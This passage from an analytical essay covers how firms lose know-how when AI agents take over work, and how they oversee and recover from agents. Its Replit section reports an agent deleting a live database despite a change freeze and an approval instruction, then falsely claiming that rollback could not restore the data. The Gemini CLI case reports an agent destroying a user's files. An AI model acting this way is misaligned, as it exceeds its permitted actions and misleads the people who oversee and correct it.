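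In another part of that research, 12 people tried three kinds of summary. They found the most errors with a "specification summary" and the fewest with a flowchart, which focused on the agent's process. Twelve people are too few to settle the ranking, but it fits the idea that reviewers benefit more from knowing what the result should be than from following every step.

Experienced users share some of these worries. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 of them and found that 13 were concerned about subtle bugs passing review and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. Still, 11 wanted the agent to check in only at key milestones, and another two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

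### Whether checking is easier than doing

One reply is that checking work is usually easier than doing it. For example, confirming that a sudoku is solved takes far less skill than solving it. If this were also true of a firm's work, people could forget how to do that work and still oversee an agent doing it.

Checking work takes less knowledge than doing it when a rule that anyone can look up settles the answer, such as whether a total is wrong. When the answer depends on the firm's history, the checker needs most of the knowledge required to do the work. Checking can also add work. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer's help made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

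Checking also becomes more tedious as agents improve. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each invoice and the agent gets 99 per cent of them right, she comes across an error every 200 minutes on average. At 99.9 per cent, she comes across one every 33 hours, which is most of a working week. Reading invoices is more active than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply, but she will have good reason to read less closely. Her firm might sensibly stop checking small invoices, since ten undetected errors in 10,000 could cost less than her salary.

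Other AI systems could do much of this checking, because they don't get bored and can read every invoice. They could also search ten years of emails, which no human reviewer would have time to do, and might find one in which the sales director alluded to his promise. They are probably better than a tired clerk at noticing errors that leave some trace in the records.

A second agent does not help when nobody has recorded the missing fact. If two checkers each miss one error in ten, independently, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if neither can know about the promise, both will approve the discount every time, so their agreement is no evidence that the discount is right. One of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they produced similar reports. That confidence is reasonable when the agents make different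 mistakes, but they may not always do so, since Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

A firm can make it easier to see what an agent has missed. *Waypoint* (2026) describes a tool that shows a coding agent's assumptions, decisions and criteria for success before a developer authorises the work. A firm could likewise require a sales agent to state its assumption that no other customer in the region has a price guarantee. If the assumption were wrong, the sales director would object at once, but someone who joined last year would probably let it pass.

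A firm could plant errors to test whether its overseers still catch them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this and cite research on airport security, where screeners see test images of threats among the real X-ray scans. They also suggest that overseers record their own decision before seeing the agent's, and regularly do the underlying task without AI. They warn that employers could misuse such monitoring to judge staff performance.

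Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling staff that some errors are planted might avoid this. A greater difficulty is planting errors that require more knowledge of the firm than a wrong total does. Only someone who knows the firm's unwritten promises can plant a discount that breaks one, so the firm would have to prepare these errors while such people still work there.

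### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page obliges providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

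- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

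These rules deal more clearly with authority than with knowledge of the firm. A regulator could read "competence" as including experience of the work, but neither article explicitly requires overseers to have done that work or to keep doing it. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either. One of the AI users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed knew that they were not checking properly, and called it "more of a discipline problem".

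Article 14 covers AI systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act and AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't* gives recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and border control as examples of the listed uses. Matching invoices and offering discounts to business customers are not listed, so a firm could delegate both without coming under Article 14. An agent that screens job applicants would be covered.

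The requirements do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act, delaying them until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It did so partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only a standard on quality management had appeared by then. Firms therefore have no harmonised standard they can use to show that their oversight works.

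Systems already in use before those dates must follow the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company that installs a recruitment agent in 2026 and leaves its design largely unchanged may never have to meet Article 14.

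## Recovering when agents fail or are withdrawn

Even competent overseers will miss some errors, and a firm can lose an agent that works well when its AI supplier withdraws the model. Either way, someone has to restore the work. Some of that requires little more than a password, but some requires people who remember how the firm used to do things.

### Stopping, undoing, carrying on and rebuilding

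Suppose an agent handles 500 invoices every working day and starts to pay some suppliers twice. The firm finds out after three weeks.

The firm has to stop the agent by cancelling its access to the payment system. That takes authority and some technical knowledge, such as which log-ins the agent uses and which other programs depend on its results, but no knowledge of invoices.

Undoing the damage is harder. The agent handled 7,500 invoices in those three weeks. If it paid 75 of them twice, restoring the database from an old backup would erase the records of 7,425 correct payments without recovering any money. Someone has to pick out the duplicates and ask the suppliers for refunds. The log may contain two payments of EUR 9,400 to one supplier in the same week, but the warehouse supervisor may be the only person who knows whether two identical deliveries arrived.

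Meanwhile, new invoices keep coming, so the firm has to process them with a different model, a simpler program, or people. Whoever organises this has to know which payments can wait and which suppliers will stop delivering if they are paid late.

The firm may also have to rebuild the lost ability by training its staff or a new system. This requires past cases, the reasons behind them, and someone who can recognise a good result. AccComp's accountants took about two years to relearn their task, even though they could still open the old software's files.

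Organisational forgetting therefore matters most for rebuilding and least for stopping an agent. A firm may be able to switch its agent off in seconds but have nobody who can settle the next day's invoices.

### The Replit deletion

The best-known accident with an agent was mainly a test of whether the damage could be undone. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, whose software builds programs from users' descriptions, deleted the live database of an app it was building for the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval.

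Tom's Hardware reported that Lemkin discovered the deletion himself on the ninth day of his experiment. The agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore it. Lemkin wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that Replit was wrong and the rollback did work.

Accounts differ over who recovered the data. Fortune writes that Lemkin did so manually, while the magazine Fast Company, quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, writes that Replit did. Both would be true if Lemkin started a restore that Replit's backups made possible.

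The backups saved the data only because a person tried the rollback after the agent had ruled it out. Trying it took scepticism more than programming skill. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's statement if he had known what he had since learned.

The agent's other statements are poor evidence too. It wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and it rated its own behaviour 95 out of 100 on a data catastrophe scale. A language model can explain an error fluently whether or not the explanation is true. A firm that asks a failed agent how bad the damage is should check the answer against its logs.

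A rollback can also remove good work. According to text quoted by The Stack, it reverts the user's own edits, database changes and the conversation with the AI. Someone may then have to remember and redo the parts that were right.

In response, Replit began separating development databases from live ones and working on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, also said that users can restore a backup with one click, according to NDTV. The separation matters most, because Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction and the agent still had the access to delete the data.

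A few days later, as Vanlightly recounts, Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of Anurag Gupta, who was trying it out. The agent tried to create a folder, failed, and moved the files there anyway, so each file overwrote the one before. Files on a personal computer can't be rolled back unless someone has set up backups.

Both men were testing a tool and soon saw that their data was gone, whereas duplicate payments could continue for months before anyone noticed. Neither accident involved a routine that many people depended on, so neither shows how well a firm could carry on without its agent.

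### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same new model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners in cyber-defence. On 12 June it received a US government order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models kept running. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

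The government and Anthropic disagreed about the reason for the cutoff. According to American Banker's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*, David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said that the government had asked Anthropic to either close a loophole in Fable 5's safeguards or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic's chief executive had refused. Anthropic maintained that weaker models could find the same software flaws. Customers had no part in the dispute and could not have prevented the cutoff by using the models more carefully.

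The obvious way to keep working was to switch to another model. Spiro (2026), in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, writes that Cosmic, which sells content-management software, automatically moved its customers' agents to Claude Opus 4.8 without downtime. The post is partly an advertisement, and it shows only that the agents kept running. Their work may have become worse. At the technology site ServeTheHome, Opus was much less accurate than Fable 5 in one software development workflow, and the work stopped.

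Security companies had fewer alternatives because they wanted Mythos 5 for its unusual ability to find software flaws. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

In *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, the advisory firm Gartner recommended that companies not rely on the supplier's automatic substitute. Instead, they should decide for each job whether another model would do, and pause work that could not tolerate lower quality or different behaviour. Processes that depended mainly on the best model's ability might "fail back" to people.

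Gartner noted that the harm was limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. That was too short a time for anyone to forget a routine, so the episode tested how quickly firms could change models but not how much their staff remembered. Losing an agent that had run accounts payable for three years would test both.

The restored model also behaved slightly differently. Anthropic had added a safety filter that blocks the reported technique and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. At Cosmic, rerouted agents stayed on Opus 4.8 until customers switched them back. A firm in this position should run its private tests on the substitute and again on the restored model.

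A narrower cutoff could have been more awkward for some firms. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, some employees would have kept the agent while colleagues working on the same cases lost it. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, warned in the Bloomberg article that blunt restrictions can "fracture teams". In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check AI users' nationality.

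### The Pentagon's slower exit

The American military had built Claude more deeply into its work. In March 2026, after a dispute over limits on military use, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the Pentagon and its contractors, allowing six months to phase them out.

Staff soon found slower ways to carry on. According to a Reuters report in Air Force Times (2026), some went back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel. The contractor Palantir had used Claude Code to build prompts and workflows for Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Palantir had to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of the software. The head of one security company estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

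Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimates that installing another model would take minutes, but that retraining the people who rely on the model would take much longer. In September, around the end of the six months, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the migration of classified work was nearly complete.

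The six months probably overstate the technical difficulty. Some staff deliberately delayed because they liked Claude or expected the government to reverse its decision, and many of those who described the disruption spoke anonymously. On the other hand, Anthropic had announced its defence contract only in July 2025, so most staff could probably still remember how they had worked before Claude.

Developers also lost agents they had created to sift through data. The Stack noted that days after the June cutoff, Nadella proposed a test of control: whether a firm can replace a general model without losing its own expertise. The Pentagon met this test only in part, because some of what its staff and contractors had learned was in workflows built for one model.

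### Firms that hired people back

If neither another model nor the remaining staff can do the work, a firm can hire people. Bussewitz reports that such reversals are common enough to have a nickname, the "AI boomerang", but that it is hard to know exactly how common. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting customer-service staff again in 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had relied too much on a chatbot to cut costs. Ford, with its 350 veteran engineers, is the other prominent example.

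Klarna could recruit from a large pool, because many people know how to deal with customers. A manufacturer that wants to recover what its former buyer knew about one supplier has to persuade that buyer to return. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, which sells employment tests, told Bussewitz that many people do not want to go back to a company that laid them off, and those who consider it ask for more money.

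*We laid him off. Then we hired him back* (Colacurcio, 2026) is a chief executive's account of such a reversal at her own technology company, Syndio. The company cut jobs in May 2026 while reorganising around AI. It dismissed a labour economist who had worked there for five years, then rehired him in August. Syndio had also given some of the remaining employees bigger jobs and a quota, and several people resigned whom Colacurcio had expected to keep. The firm therefore lost knowledge it had not decided to give up. Colacurcio does not write that an AI system had failed at the economist's work, so the case is better evidence about reorganisation than about agents.

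Most figures on rehiring come from companies with something to sell. Colacurcio cites a study by Robert Half, a staffing firm that earns money when companies hire, in which three in ten employers had eliminated positions after introducing AI and later added them back. A company that restored one job out of a hundred could count as much in this figure as one that restored them all. The figure also doesn't show why the jobs came back, since some employers may have had more work.

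Gartner, which sells advice on such decisions, predicts that by 2029 firms will need to rehire 30 per cent of the employees they laid off because AI replaced them, often at a much higher cost. This forecast is about workers, so it does not confirm Robert Half's count of employers, even though the numbers match. It also implies that firms will not need to rehire the other 70 per cent.

*Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires* (Tilo, 2026) reports that American employers cited AI in 116,175 announced job cuts between January and early September. If Gartner's figure applied to all of them, about 35,000 people would need rehiring. But firms do not carry out every cut they announce, and some blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

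Beaumont adds that companies do not always publicise their reversals, so known cases may understate the total. A better study would follow a random sample of eliminated jobs and record whether the same person returned and how long the work took to regain its old quality. This would also show how much of the firm's knowledge rehiring recovers.

### How much practice is enough

A firm that keeps some of its staff can avoid depending on the job market, provided they can still do the work. Airlines have long faced the risk that skills fade without use, because pilots on modern aircraft fly by hand for only a small part of most flights.

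In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Their performance was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was on.

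The study was small and did not test the same pilots before they began using automation. Airline pilots also have regular simulator training, so they never stopped using these skills entirely. Still, the results suggest that a clerk who has stopped handling invoices may remember how to enter a payment but struggle to notice that a delivery note makes no sense. Arthur and colleagues (1998) reviewed many experiments in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* and similarly found that skill loss grew with the time since people last practised, and was greater for mental tasks than for physical ones.

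How often people need to practise depends on the rate of loss. If skill declines at a constant proportional rate and each refresher fully restores it, the longest safe gap is

t = ln(1/m) / r

Here m is the lowest acceptable share of full skill and r is the rate of loss. To stay above 90 per cent of full skill, a clerk would need a refresher about every four months at Caosun and Aral's illustrative rate of 0.3 a year, or about every two and a half months at Benkard's rate of 4 per cent a month for Lockheed. To stay above 80 per cent, the clerk would need one about every nine months at the first rate, or every five and a half months at the second.

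These figures are only a starting point, because neither rate measures how fast an individual forgets. A firm can work out how often its clerks need practice by testing them on old invoices with known answers one, three and six months after they last worked unaided. It can then schedule practice before their results would fall too far.

The practice need not take much staff time. If clerks settle 5 per cent of 10,000 monthly invoices without help and each takes ten minutes, the work takes about 83 hours a month, roughly half of one full-time job. The firm can also use these invoices to check the agent, by having it process them without paying them and comparing its answers with the clerks'. If the agent is wrong on 1 per cent, the clerks should find about five errors a month, provided they have kept the skill to recognise them.

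A random 5 per cent of invoices will be mostly easy ones, and results from pilots suggest that judgement needs practice more than routine entry does. The firm should therefore add some disputes and let the clerks handle the whole case, including the calls to the buyer and the warehouse. It will still need a random sample to estimate the agent's overall error rate.

### Skill without enough people

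Even fully skilled staff can't cover for a failed agent if there are too few of them. Suppose ten clerks used to settle 50 invoices a day each, and only two remain after the firm introduces the agent. In an outage of 12 working days, about as long as the one in June, 6,000 invoices would arrive. The two clerks could settle 1,200 of them, leaving 4,800 unsettled.

A fallback drill reveals this problem with little disruption. If the firm turns the agent off for a day, the clerks handle 100 invoices and the agent clears the other 400 the next day. Staff may also discover that nobody has a log-in for the payment system or knows who can approve an urgent payment. But an announced drill makes the firm look better prepared than it is, because people prepare for it, and a drill on a quiet day reveals little about how staff would cope at the end of the month. A one-day drill is also too short to maintain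 skills, so it cannot replace regular practice.

The other safeguards help with different parts of recovery.

| Safeguard | What it helps with | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible actions | Undoing | Delay and storage | Cannot take back a message someone has read |
| Rotation between jobs | Carrying on | Slower work while people learn | Knowledge may stay shallow |
| Work for juniors that the tool cannot do | Rebuilding | Lower output now, and seniors' time | Takes years to produce an expert |
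| Recorded reasons | Undoing and rebuilding | Experts' time | The reasons may be incomplete or wrong |
| Exit plans | Carrying on | A tested alternative | May assume skills that staff have lost |

Making an agent's actions reversible usually gives a firm the most protection for the money. Holding payments overnight means suppliers are paid a day later, but it gives the firm time to run a simple check for duplicates. Separating test and live systems, as at Replit, limits how much damage an agent can do. Neither measure protects the firm from a mistake that still looks correct the next morning.

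Rotation suits routines that cross several departments. A clerk who spends a month each year in purchasing can take over some of the buyer's enquiries during an outage and will know whom to ask about the rest. The clerk and the buyer will each be slower at the other's job, so the firm should probably rotate people only between jobs that depend on each other.

In Catrinescu's model, the apprenticeship policy of giving juniors difficult work lowers output from the start and benefits the firm only in the long run. A firm that expects better agents soon may reasonably decide against the policy, but it is then assuming that it will never need the experts it would have trained to repair or replace those agents.

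Recording the reason for each instruction is especially useful when a firm changes models. The auditors may require the agent to "check the total twice", or a developer may have added that instruction because the old model was bad at arithmetic. Without the reason, the person moving the workflow to a new model cannot tell whether to keep it. Explaining each instruction in one sentence takes little time while its author still works at the firm.

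### Exit plans in EU financial rules

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit plans for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. Firms must document and test these plans, and work out how they would move the service to another supplier or bring it in-house. Their contracts must also provide for a transition period in which the old supplier keeps the service running.

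A transition period would have been little use in June, because the government's order took effect at once and Anthropic could not lawfully keep serving foreign customers. Gartner notes that most business contracts with AI suppliers do not provide for a suspension by a government. For a cutoff like that, a bank needs a substitute it has already tested on its own cases.

Bringing the work in-house also assumes that the staff can do it. A bank might export every prompt and log, as its plan requires, and then find that no employee has assessed a loan without the agent for three years. The test of the plan should therefore include a few days in which employees process real applications with the agent switched off and experienced assessors check the results.
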